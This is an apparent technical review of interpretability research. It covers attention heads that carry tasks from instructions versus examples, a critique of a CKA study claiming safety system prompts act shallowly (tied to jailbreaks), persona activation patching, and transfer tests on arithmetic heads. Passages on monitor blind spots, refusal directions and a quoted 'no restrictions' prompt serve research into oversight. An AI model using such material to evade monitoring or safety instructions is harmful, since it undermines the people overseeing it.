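| Median head | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

The instruction heads have a larger effect with examples (0.37) than the example heads have with instructions (0.19). But the top-ranked heads generally have larger effects with examples. As a share of what the best heads achieve in each setting, the instruction heads reach 25% with examples and the example heads reach 28% with instructions. The example heads lead by more on this measure in the other three models, so the asymmetry depends on whether effects are compared in absolute terms or as shares.

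The four shared heads in this model may also account for much of both figures. If they had average effects for their sets, they would contribute 0.29 of the 0.37 points and 0.13 of the 0.19, and the remaining heads would have little effect in the other setting.

### From equal answers to equal computation

Two prompts that produce the same answer can thus rely on different heads to convey the task. An explanation of how a model translates after ten examples may not hold when a user simply asks for a translation. A monitor that tracks the heads that convey a task from examples might miss the same task when it is given as an instruction.

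The model may use only partly separate mechanisms for examples and instructions. A function vector contains information about the task, and later components still have to retrieve "Cairo". Different heads might read the examples and the instruction, then write signals that the same later components use. Davidson and colleagues' results fit this picture in one respect, since the shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs under the two types of prompt were also more alike.

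Experiments across training stages support the same conclusion. Adding instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models raised accuracy substantially in three of the base models, almost to the level of the tuned ones, but had little or no benefit in the Llama-3.2 models. Where the transfer works, the base model must already have later components that respond to the vector. Further training may mainly have improved the model's ability to produce such a vector from an instruction. In OLMo-2, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample responses and again after training on people's preferences between responses, but a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

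However, transfer alone can't show that the earlier steps are shared, because later layers can respond to a task vector whichever heads produced it. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo et al., 2025) reports that, in models that process both text and images, a vector derived only from instructions can convey a task, and that task vectors also work across text and images.

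### Could the baselines explain the difference?

The two sets of heads might differ because the researchers compared them with different uninformative prompts. Unlike a fragment about the cattle egret, shuffled capitals still show what kind of answer to give.

Suppose one head's output carries only the information that the answer should be a city. After shuffled capitals, that output might leave the probability of "Cairo" at 0.05, because the prompt already suggests a city. After the egret fragment, the same output might raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.02. These figures are invented. The head would rank highly for instructions and poorly for examples, even though its output was the same in both.

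Davidson and colleagues addressed part of this concern by comparing the top heads for each of the three replacements. The sets were similar, so the result doesn't depend on one peculiar choice. The set for instructions from other tasks differed somewhat from the others, perhaps because these prompts still indicate that there is some task to do. But unlike shuffled capitals, none of the replacements reliably indicates the right kind of answer, so the similarity among them can't rule out a difference between all three and the shuffled examples.

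The mixed vectors do not settle the matter either, because they use the same two sets of heads and so would carry over any bias the baselines introduced when the heads were selected. A better test would use the same kind of baseline for both types of prompt. For the capitals task, a researcher could replace the instruction with one about the past tense, and the examples with ten correct examples of the past tense. If the overlap stayed at about four heads, the baselines would probably not explain it.

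*Causal Head Gating* (2025) uses a method that needs no uninformative prompts, and its results make it less likely that the baselines explain everything. It trains a mask over a model's heads to preserve performance on one type of prompt while destroying it on the other. When the task was forming plurals, the mask trained to preserve learning from examples reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero, but accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. The opposite mask was less selective, reducing accuracy with examples to zero but also cutting accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Because training searches for the most selective mask, even this separation may be sharper than the one in the model's normal operation.

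### Heads that both kinds of prompt use

Another way of choosing heads produces much more overlap. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) decoded each head's output with the logit lens and looked for words that describe the task. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the output of head 25 in layer 16 decodes to words such as "cities" when the model has to name a capital, whether the prompt contains examples or an instruction. When the task is to name a product's manufacturer, the same head's output decodes to "companies".

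Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared 73% of them on average. Most of these heads were not among the top 20 function-vector heads. This explains how the same model can seem to use mostly different heads for instructions and examples in one study and mostly the same heads in another.

The criterion was lenient, however, because a head qualified if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its top ten words was on a list for the task. Using the same list for both types of prompt also favours heads that produce the same output in both. Patching provides more convincing evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged these heads' outputs from instructions or from examples, scaled them up and inserted them into prompts that contained only the question. Both sources improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task,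 such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

The criterion for selecting heads matters even when the task always comes from the same kind of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The researchers also built "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept. These depended much less on the format, as expected given how the heads were chosen.

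Davidson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues examined heads only at the last position, after the model has read the whole prompt. At earlier positions, the model probably processes examples differently from an instruction, because it has to infer the task from them. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the identity of a task can be decoded through much of a few-shot prompt, but that a representation that can make the model perform the task in another context appears only at certain key tokens.

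Different prompts for the same task can also activate the same heads to different degrees. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on antonyms could vary fourfold between prompts that asked for the same thing. The lexical task heads tended to produce larger outputs when the model answered correctly, and scaling them up corrected some wrong answers. An ambiguous example could weaken the heads for the intended task. When a list meant to show the manufacturer of each item paired the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. In such prompts, the heads for naming a manufacturer were less active and those for naming a country were more active.

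## What system prompts and personas change inside a model

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's first message. It might tell the model to play a character (a persona), write in a certain format or refuse certain requests. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal vectors of 17 instruction-tuned models under 20 system prompts. They concluded that personas and format instructions restructure a model's computation, while safety instructions register but have only a shallow effect on it. They offer this as an explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety instructions.

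The conclusion matters to anyone who relies on a system prompt for safety, but it depends on a similarity score that can miss the kind of change a safety prompt might make.

### How the similarity score works

The score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing different networks. Two networks may represent the same things with their neurons in a different order, so comparing their vectors number by number would be meaningless. CKA measures whether the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart in both networks.

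Usama and Chang used CKA to compare a model with itself. For one question and one layer, let $X$ be a matrix with a row for each of $n$ tokens, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix under another system prompt. Centring subtracts the average row from every row:

$$\tilde{X} = HX, \qquad \tilde{Y} = HY, \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The score is then

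$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde{X}^\top \tilde{X} \rVert_F \; \lVert \tilde{Y}^\top \tilde{Y} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the same as taking every pair of tokens, multiplying their dot product in $\tilde{X}$ by their dot product in $\tilde{Y}$, and adding up the results. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products. It is 1 if the tables match up to scale and 0 if they have nothing in common.

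Rotating all the vectors together or multiplying them by the same number doesn't change the CKA score. This is useful for comparing different networks, but less so for comparing a model with itself. The later layers have fixed weights that read particular directions, so rotating the residual stream could change everything they compute while CKA stayed at 1.

Usama and Chang averaged CKA over 100 questions and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. The penetration depth of a system prompt $s$ is the share of layers it changes, compared with a baseline $s_0$ that has no system prompt:

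$$\text{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,\overline{\text{CKA}}^{(\ell)}(s, s_0) < 0.95\,\right]$$

If a model has 32 layers and the average is below 0.95 in eight of them, the penetration depth is 25%.

### Deep personas and shallow safety instructions

The system prompts fell into five types, with four prompts of each. Averaged over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the results were:

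| Type | Example | Penetration depth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% | 9.2 |
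| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% | 9.7 |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Safety prompts were slightly longer on average than persona prompts (15.0 tokens against 13.8), so length doesn't explain their low figure.

The overall share of layers that changed ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. In the Qwen family, the share rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then stayed near 20%. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was 64.2%. Personas also changed more layers than safety instructions did in the largest models, with 81.5% against 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B.

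The content of the prompts explains their penetration depth better than their category names do. "You are a physics professor at MIT" is a domain prompt, though it also assigns a character, and domain prompts had about half the penetration depth of persona prompts. Among the personas, the deepest was a Shakespearean actor who responds in iambic pentameter (61.2%), followed by a Python programmer who writes only code (54.5%). The shallowest was a kindergarten teacher (36.2%). Usama and Chang suggest that depth increases the more the requested style differs from the model's usual one.

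This suggests a simple explanation for the safety result. A model playing a Shakespearean actor has to change every answer, while a model with a safety prompt has to change only its answers to harmful requests. The 100 questions covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, and Usama and Chang do not mention any harmful requests among them. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, a model that follows its safety prompt perfectly should answer as it would without the prompt. Low penetration on such questions is therefore to be expected whether or not the safety prompt works.

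Usama and Chang acknowledge that safety prompts require models to refuse only a narrow class of requests, but they treat the low figure as evidence of weakness. They did not test the prompts against jailbreaks or check whether models with lower penetration were easier to jailbreak.

### Which tokens were compared

CKA is meaningful only if each row of $X$ corresponds to the same-numbered row of $Y$. But two system prompts rarely have the same number of tokens, so the complete inputs do not line up. Usama and Chang describe the rows only as "$n$ input tokens" for the same question, and do not specify which tokens they kept or how they paired them.

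The natural choice would be to compare the tokens of the user's question, which are the same in every condition. Pairing the inputs from the first token onward would compare the vectors of different words, and the score would partly reflect the lengths of the prompts. But comparing the whole question gives little weight to the last position, where the model produces its answer, so a change limited to that position could determine the answer and still have little effect on the score.

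Short inputs cause a further problem. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are few rows and many columns. For two matrices with $n$ rows and $P$ columns each, an approximation they cite reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + n + 1}$$

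A 20-token question in a model with 4,096 dimensions would give a score of 0.995. At that width, unrelated random vectors would score above 0.95 with fewer than about 215 tokens.

Unlike random data, real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions. With 50 directions instead of 4,096, the formula gives 0.70 for 20 tokens. The size of the bias in these experiments is therefore unknown, but the bias pushes scores towards 1 and makes changes harder to see. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA and a control that shuffles the rows of one matrix. Usama and Chang cite this work but report using the standard formula.

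### How far the threshold lies from the null

To justify the cutoff of 0.95, Usama and Chang estimated how much CKA varies when the system prompt stays the same. They report an average of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003 and state that the cutoff is about 300 standard deviations lower. Their own figures give a much smaller distance:

$$\frac{0.997 - 0.95}{0.003} \approx 15.7$$

A distance of 300 standard deviations would require a standard deviation of about 0.00016. But 16 standard deviations is still a wide margin, so the error doesn't mean that ordinary noise explains the layers below 0.95.

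The noise estimate is hard to interpret. Running the same model twice on the same input should give nearly identical vectors and a CKA of 1. Usama and Chang call their comparison "split-half" without explaining what they split. If they compared two halves of the tokens, CKA's bias towards 1 could produce a high score even though the rows did not correspond.

The significance tests may have used only 11 models rather than 14. Personas and format instructions each differed from safety and minimal prompts, with $p = 0.010$ in all four comparisons. This is the smallest value the test can give with 11 models after a correction for ten comparisons. With 14 models, the smallest possible value would be about 0.001.

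The cutoff also affects how large the changes seem. OLMo-2-7B's figure is 54.5% with a cutoff of 0.90 and 81.8% with 0.99. The models' ranking stays nearly the same, but a claim that a prompt changes half of a model's layers is true only for a particular cutoff.

### A shift that CKA cannot detect

Suppose that a system prompt adds the same vector $v$ to every token's vector, so that $Y = X + \mathbf{1}v^\top$. Centring gives

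$$HY = HX + H\mathbf{1}v^\top$$

The last term is zero, because

$$H\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1} - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}(\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{1}) = \mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1} = 0$$

So $\tilde{Y}$ is the same as $\tilde{X}$, and CKA is exactly 1 however large $v$ is.

If three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), their average is (1, 1), and centring gives (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding (10, 0) to each original vector moves the average to (11, 1), but centring still gives the same three vectors. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes centring as a way to remove the influence of such offsets.

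An offset $v$ can change what a model writes. If we ignore layer normalisation, adding $v$ to the final residual-stream vectors adds $W_U v$ to the logits. If that raises the logit of "Sorry" by 5 relative to "Sure", the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" increase about 150-fold.

Researchers use shifts of this kind to control a model's behaviour. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a method in which the model answers 20 questions under a system prompt that encourages a trait, then again under one that encourages its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two runs is called a persona vector. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), researchers added such vectors to the residual stream at every step as the model generated text. In one example, adding the vector for an "arbiter" persona made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model stop reasoning once it had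 committed to a solution. The average difference in activations between two system prompts can therefore be enough to change behaviour, but centring removes this difference before CKA compares the activations.

These experiments added the vector to the tokens the model generated, whereas Usama and Chang measured CKA on its input. A uniform shift is also unlikely to stay uniform through many layers, because attention and MLPs respond differently at each position. A large shift in an early layer would therefore probably lower CKA in later layers, so safety prompts probably don't just add exactly the same vector everywhere.

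But the shift doesn't have to be exact. Usama and Chang prove that if $E$ is the change that remains after centring, then approximately

$$1 - \text{CKA} \le \frac{2\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde{X}^\top\tilde{X}\rVert_F}$$

Because $E$ enters as a square, small changes barely affect the score. If its size is 10% of $\sqrt{\lVert \tilde{X}^\top\tilde{X}\rVert_F}$, CKA falls by at most about 0.02. The change must be at least 16% to reach the cutoff. The researchers regard this as useful protection against noise, but it means a prompt could add a large uniform shift and a further moderate change without any layer counting as changed.

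They also cite Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and they take this to support the idea that safety prompts act shallowly. But if one direction controls refusal, a prompt that moves the activations along it could change behaviour a lot while changing CKA very little.

### When CKA exaggerates a change

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some points, or just one, far from the others lowers the score, even if later layers ignore the direction of the move. For example, suppose 20 token vectors vary equally in nine directions, and one of average size moves very far away. Their formula then gives a CKA of $\sqrt{9}/19 \approx 0.16$, although the other 19 vectors haven't moved.

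So a shift that reaches all the tokens leaves CKA at 1, but the same shift in only some of them can lower it greatly. This is another reason it matters which tokens Usama and Chang compared.

Davari and colleagues also altered networks to raise or lower CKA without substantially changing their behavior. They cite earlier work in which removing low-variance directions made probes much less accurate but hardly affected CKA. The high figures for personas therefore need causal evidence as much as the low ones for safety do. Persona prompts do change what models write, but a CKA of 0.90 in layer 12 doesn't show that the answer's style depends on that layer.

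### What the probe adds

Usama and Chang found that information from a safety prompt reaches the tokens of the question even when the prompt has a low penetration depth. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the type of system prompt from the difference between the vectors with and without the prompt. In the 14 smaller models, accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang describe this as encoding without restructuring.

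The probe shows that the activations contain information about the prompt, which the theorem on distinct activations already makes likely. It is less clear that the models represent a category such as "safety". The data consisted of 19 prompts, each combined with the same 100 questions, and Usama and Chang don't report keeping any prompt out of the training data. A probe could learn to recognise each prompt individually and match it to its label. Testing the probe on safety prompts that weren't in its training data, or assigning the prompts to categories at random, would help distinguish the two explanations.

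A uniform shift would also produce an accurate probe and a high CKA. If each prompt added its own fixed vector to every token, the difference given to the probe would be that vector, which would identify the prompt almost perfectly, and CKA would stay at 1. The probe therefore can't support the claim that the model reads a safety instruction without acting on it, because a shift strong enough to control the answer would give the same results.

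### Opposite instructions with matching profiles

One of the four prompts in the safety category was "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Usama and Chang plotted CKA at every layer for this prompt and for the three restrictive prompts. The two curves had an average correlation of 0.997 in the smaller models and 0.998 in both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. They conclude that restricting a model and removing its restrictions use the same pathways.

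However, each curve compares a prompt with the baseline, not the two prompts with each other. Suppose the restrictive prompt changes the centred activations by $E$ and the permissive one by $-E$. The drop in CKA depends mainly on the square of the change, so the two curves would be almost the same even though the changes were opposite. The result suggests that both kinds of prompt change the same layers by similar amounts, but it doesn't show the direction of the changes or whether they affect refusal. The curves may also have similar shapes because some layers respond more than others to any prompt, so it would help to know how strongly the curves for safety prompts correlate with those for minimal prompts.

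### What the patching test covers

CKA alone can't show that a change affects behaviour, so Usama and Chang also used activation patching. In each model, they chose the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest. They ran the model with a system prompt, replaced the activations in one group with those from a run without a system prompt, and measured how much the output changed.

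The test used ten requests for Python code, such as code to check whether a number is prime or to reverse a string. The score was the share of output lines that looked like code, judged by indentation, brackets and keywords. A model passed if patching the most-changed layers altered the score by at least 0.01 more than patching the least-changed layers. Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, patching the most-changed layers altered the score by more than 0.42, while patching the least-changed layers altered it by less than 0.03.

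These large differences show that some of the changes CKA detects affect the form of the answer. But the test doesn't include harmful requests or measure refusal or any other safety behaviour. A safety prompt could make a model refuse to write malware without changing how it reverses a string.

The comparison between the two groups of layers is also weak. Patching the least-changed layers was likely to have a smaller effect whether or not CKA is a good guide to what matters, because their replacement activations were closer to the originals. A control group with changes of similar size but different CKA scores would have tested the measure more directly.

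The group labels can also be misleading. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a penetration depth of 3.6% is one layer out of 28, so at least some of the five "affected" layers were probably above the cutoff. SmolLM2-1.7B, the only model to fail, had a depth equivalent to one layer out of 24.

As further evidence that CKA reflects behaviour, Usama and Chang report that models with greater penetration depth also gave answers that differed more between system prompts, measured by text overlap (a rank correlation of 0.76 across the 17 models). This supports a link between large internal changes and varied wording. It doesn't show that a small change in activations has a small effect on safety, since refusing one request in a hundred would hardly affect the average overlap.

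The study broadly describes which prompts alter the relations among token vectors, and the contrast between personas and safety instructions appears in many models. We can't tell from the low safety figure whether models act on safety instructions when they apply.

### Changing one word of a persona

A smaller study avoids the problem of matching tokens by keeping the prompts the same length. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a system prompt such as "You are a good student." and changed only the adjective. They used 16 one-token identities, including racial and colour terms as well as words such as "intelligent" and "dull". The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant."

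The model then answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. The effects on accuracy were small. For students with negative attributes, the probability of the right answer was 0.27 percentage points lower on average than for those with positive ones. But a persona could change individual answers in both directions:

| Personas compared | Only the first was right | Only the second was right | Share of all questions |
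|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad student | 272 | 245 | 3.7% |
| Dumb and bad student | 237 | 255 | 3.5% |
| Helpful assistant and Asian student | 262 | 227 | 3.5% |
| White and Black student | 188 | 157 | 2.5% |
| Good and sharp student | 71 | 72 | 1.0% |

Replacing "good" with "bad" changed whether the answer was right on 517 questions, but the total number of right answers fell by only 27. Much of the effect probably comes from questions where the model was almost undecided, so a slight change was enough to alter its choice.

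To find out which components carried the effect, Poonia and Jain took the questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and incorrectly with the second. They ran it with the second persona while restoring one component's output from the first. Their score for a component was the rise in the right answer's logit minus the average rise for all four options:

$$\Delta_r = \Delta l_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Delta l_k$$

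If patching raises the right answer's logit by 0.3 and the average by 0.1, the score is 0.2. A component that lowers the logits of the wrong answers therefore also raises the score.

Across ten pairs of personas, the largest effects came from MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11. In the first MLP layer, patching only the position of the identity word had nearly as much effect as patching every position. This is expected because the prompts differ only at that word, and little information about it can have moved to other positions that early. In later MLP layers, patching that position had much less effect.

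The early MLPs affected the answer only through later layers, which use their output. When the researchers changed only what each layer added directly to the final vector, only MLPs near the end of the network had an effect. Poonia and Jain propose that the first MLPs turn the identity word into a richer representation, which heads in the middle layers then carry to the rest of the prompt. They also argue that the early MLPs process meaning and not just syntax. Patching can't confirm this, because an MLP that only passed on which word was there would give similar results.

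### Heads that attend to the identity word

The researchers then patched individual heads and identified twelve with large effects. Restoring eight of them raised the score for the right answer, and restoring the other four lowered it:

| Effect of restoring the head | Heads |
|---|---|
| Raised the score | Head 25 in layers 9, 10, 11 and 15; heads 26 and 27 in layer 11; head 29 in layer 12; head 14 in layer 13 |
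| Lowered the score | Head 11 in layer 12; heads 3 and 16 in layer 13; head 26 in layer 15 |

Five of the twelve heads attended more to racial identities than to other identity words: head 25 in layers 9 and 10, head 26 in layer 11, and heads 3 and 14 in layer 13. Head 16 in layer 13 attended mainly to colour terms. The comparison used five questions per subject, weighted attention by the size of the information each head copied, and relied on manual inspection.

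In a further test, the researchers replaced the MLP activations for a racial or colour identity with those for a positive or negative attribute. The heads that had attended strongly to the identity word then attended to it much less. Patching the first MLP layer produced most of this drop. This supports a path from the identity word through the early MLPs to heads in the second half of the network.

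Poonia and Jain also suggest that these components introduce bias, because patching in activations from the helpful assistant improved the answers of the Asian and White students. But they had selected questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so the improvement is unsurprising. The Asian student got another 227 questions right that the assistant got wrong. On those questions, patching the student's activations into the assistant might make the same components seem to introduce bias through the assistant's prompt.

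The experiments also don't establish a change in reliance, since the same MLPs and heads may process both "good" and "bad".

Poonia and Jain repeated the layer tests in two larger models, but not the head tests, so the evidence for the twelve heads comes only from the smallest model. Results were largely the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with strong effects in early MLPs and middle attention layers, although the effect for the White and Black students was unusually small. Qwen-2.5-1.5B also showed the main pattern, but its first attention layer and its 18th MLP layer had large effects that they could not explain. The general path therefore has some support in all three models.

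## When a head's activation is moved to another prompt

Suppose that ablating a head makes a model worse at adding clock times, that restoring the head's output repairs the damage, and that a probe can tell from this output whether the prompt asks for addition. Quirke (2026) argues in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer* that these results don't show that the head represents addition. If the head held the operation itself, moving its output into a prompt that asks for subtraction should push the model towards adding. This didn't clearly happen with any of the heads that passed the other checks.

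Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as whether they are odd or even), dates and clock times. Factual questions served as a further control.

### Four kinds of evidence

Ablation shows whether a task depends on a head. Quirke set a head's output to zero at every position and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Some heads matter for almost everything, so the score subtracts the largest damage to any other task:

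$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{task}}(h) - \max_{f \ne \text{task}} \Delta_f(h)$$

Here $\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to task $f$ from ablating head $h$. Quirke used this score to choose five heads for each model and task. In 13 of the 18 model-task combinations, which include the factual questions, ablating the five heads damaged the chosen task clearly more than the other tasks.

The subtraction is a sensible precaution, because *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* reports that in three models of similar size, ablating heads chosen for one fact-extraction task also broadly damaged performance on other fact-extraction tasks. Whether a head looks selective also depends on the measure. Ablating Qwen's leading arithmetic head lowered the log-probability of right answers mostly in arithmetic, but the share of exactly right answers fell by 9.2 percentage points in arithmetic and by up to 10 points on other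 tasks.

Zero ablation may also pick out the wrong heads. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* describes a head for which zero ablation reduced an induction-related feature by 57%, while mean ablation increased it by 7%.

A probe shows whether a head's output contains information about the task. Quirke's probe averaged the outputs for each type of task, then assigned a new output to the nearest average. Given the outputs of all five heads, it identified the type of task 76–93% of the time. However, heads picked at random from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well, so we learn little from this result about what makes the chosen heads special. Identifying the type of task is easier than identifying the operation. The task could be identified as a comparison 91% of the time from the outputs of Mistral's five comparison heads, but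 the specific comparison could be identified only 4% of the time from the leading head's output.

Restoration shows where in the text a head matters. Quirke zeroed a head at every position, then put back its normal output at only some positions and measured what share of the damage this repaired. For Qwen's leading arithmetic head, restoring the prompt positions repaired 2% of the damage and restoring the answer positions repaired all of it, so that head matters while the model is producing the answer. A head that selects the operation while the model processes the question should show the opposite pattern.

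Transfer between prompts is the fourth kind of evidence. This is activation patching from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation. Take these two invented prompts:

- Source: "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" The right answer is 5:00.
- Target: "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?" The right answer is 11:00.

If the head's output carries "add", inserting it into the target prompt should raise the probability of 5:00, the source answer. Quirke requires that probability to rise more than it does in the controls, and the model's top-ranked answer to change on some prompts. A small rise alone would show only that the head influences the answer, which the ablation had already established.

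### The Qwen heads for clock times

Qwen's five heads for clock times looked very promising on the first three kinds of evidence. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats. When Quirke ablated only the leading head, restoring its output in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. The head therefore seems to matter while the model processes the question.

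Moving that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats. Without a control, this would look like good evidence that the head carries the operation. Quirke then repeated the test with source and target prompts that asked for the same operation in different wording or contexts:

| What Quirke moved | Rise in the source answer, different operation | Rise in the source answer, same operation |
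|---|---|---|
| The leading head's output | 1.209 nats | 1.338 nats |
| The outputs of all five heads | 1.328 nats | 1.600 nats |

In the same-operation control, the source and target prompts ask for the same operation, so a switch from subtraction to addition can't explain the rise in the source answer's probability. Something else in the source prompt must cause it. If the source answer started at a probability of 2%, it would reach about 6.7% after the patch that changes the operation and 7.6% after the control patch. The unspecific effect is large enough to account for the whole rise after the operation-changing patch, so none of that rise is left to attribute to "add".

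The control doesn't rule out that the head's output contains information about the operation. The two kinds of pair differ in more than the operation, so a specific effect could be hidden, for example if the different wording in the control caused a larger disturbance than the closely matched prompts in the main test.

Quirke also checked other candidate answers and found that impossible times and badly formatted answers became more likely along with the source answer. Adding 3 hours to 2:00 can't explain the increase for impossible times, which makes specific transfer less likely. The patch seems to carry over general context from the source prompt.

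The leading head is in the first layer, which suggests why it can matter without holding an operation. It reads only the tokens and their positions, so at most it could record that a word such as "after" is present. Later layers may depend on that record to interpret the question, which would explain both the damage from ablation and the repair.

### What the other controls rule out

An activation might carry the source prompt's answer instead of its operation. In the example above, the source answer, 5:00, would become more likely in either case. The same-answer control distinguishes the two by using prompts that need different operations but have the same answer, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 8:00?" and "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?", which both give 11:00. If a head's activation carries "add", moving it from the first prompt to the second should make 5:00 more likely and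 11:00 less likely. If it carries the answer, 11:00 should become more likely. Quirke considers this control underused.

A patch can also change the answer just because it is a large disturbance. The matched-random control tests for this by inserting a random change of the same size, and the real patch has to have a larger effect. Another useful check is to patch a prompt with its own activations, which should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the patching procedure has a fault. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) plans the same check for a different purpose and adds a patch from an unrelated problem, to see whether any activation from the source condition would have the same effect.

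*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) took 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the vector at the last position with one from another question. Vectors from matched questions corrected 57.1% of the answers, and vectors from randomly chosen questions corrected 31.0%, so more than half of the apparent success didn't need a match. The paper made the replacement at layer 27 of the 28-layer model, where the vector may already contain a "yes" or "no". A same-answer control would be needed to rule this out.

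### Repair without transfer

The other heads and groups of heads in Quirke's main comparison failed in a simpler way or for the same reason as the Qwen head:

| Model and task | What Quirke moved | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers | Third-ranked head | 100% | +0.001 nats |
| Llama, comparisons | Second-ranked head | 95% | −0.210 nats |
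| Llama, comparisons | Third-ranked head | 104% | −0.015 nats |
| Mistral, dates | Leading head | 102% | +0.001 nats |
| Mistral, dates | All five heads | 98% | −0.006 nats |
| Mistral, comparisons | Leading head | 95% | +0.126 nats |
| Mistral, comparisons | All five heads | 83% | +0.088 nats |

A repair above 100% means the model did slightly better than when it was intact. In the first five rows, the source answer hardly changed in likelihood or became less likely. Mistral's comparison heads made it slightly more likely, but it moved about as much in the controls. With the leading head, for instance, the source answer gained 0.236 nats relative to the right answer when the operation changed and 0.279 when the operation stayed the same.

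The Llama comparison heads are the most informative failures. Ablating and restoring them had given clear results, and the source and target prompts contained the same numbers, with the task being to find the largest in one and the smallest in the other. Patching the prompt with its own activations had almost no effect, so a faulty procedure probably doesn't explain the failure.

Quirke suggests that many of these heads help the model keep track of the request while it reads the prompt, without storing the operation in a form that works in other prompts. Restoring a head's own output returns the model to a state its later layers can use. The same output may be of little use to those layers when the other activations come from a different prompt. This interpretation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

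### Operations that do transfer

A failed transfer is informative only if the test would succeed when a transferable state exists. As a positive control, Quirke recovered known function vectors, which carry a task from examples into other prompts, showing that the procedure can move some tasks. Such a check isn't guaranteed to succeed, since *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports failing to get function vectors to work in Gemma 3 models.

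But function vectors are an easier case. Researchers often add them to a prompt that contains a word but no task, so the vector only has to supply the task. A clock-time prompt already contains "before", which the patch has to override. A function vector also combines the average outputs of several heads, whereas most of the patches in the table moved one head's output from a single prompt. A method can therefore detect function vectors and still miss the kind of state tested with clock-time prompts.

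*Causality ≠ Invariance* tested a harder case, a prompt that mixed examples of two tasks. After examples of antonyms and of translation into French, Llama-3.1-70B tended to translate "salty" and gave the English antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. Adding a function vector from English antonym examples raised this by 56 percentage points. A vector from French antonym examples most increased the probabilities of the beginnings of French antonyms. A vector from multiple-choice antonym examples mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. So a vector can override a task that the prompt suggests, but it may also carry over the language or format of the examples it came from.

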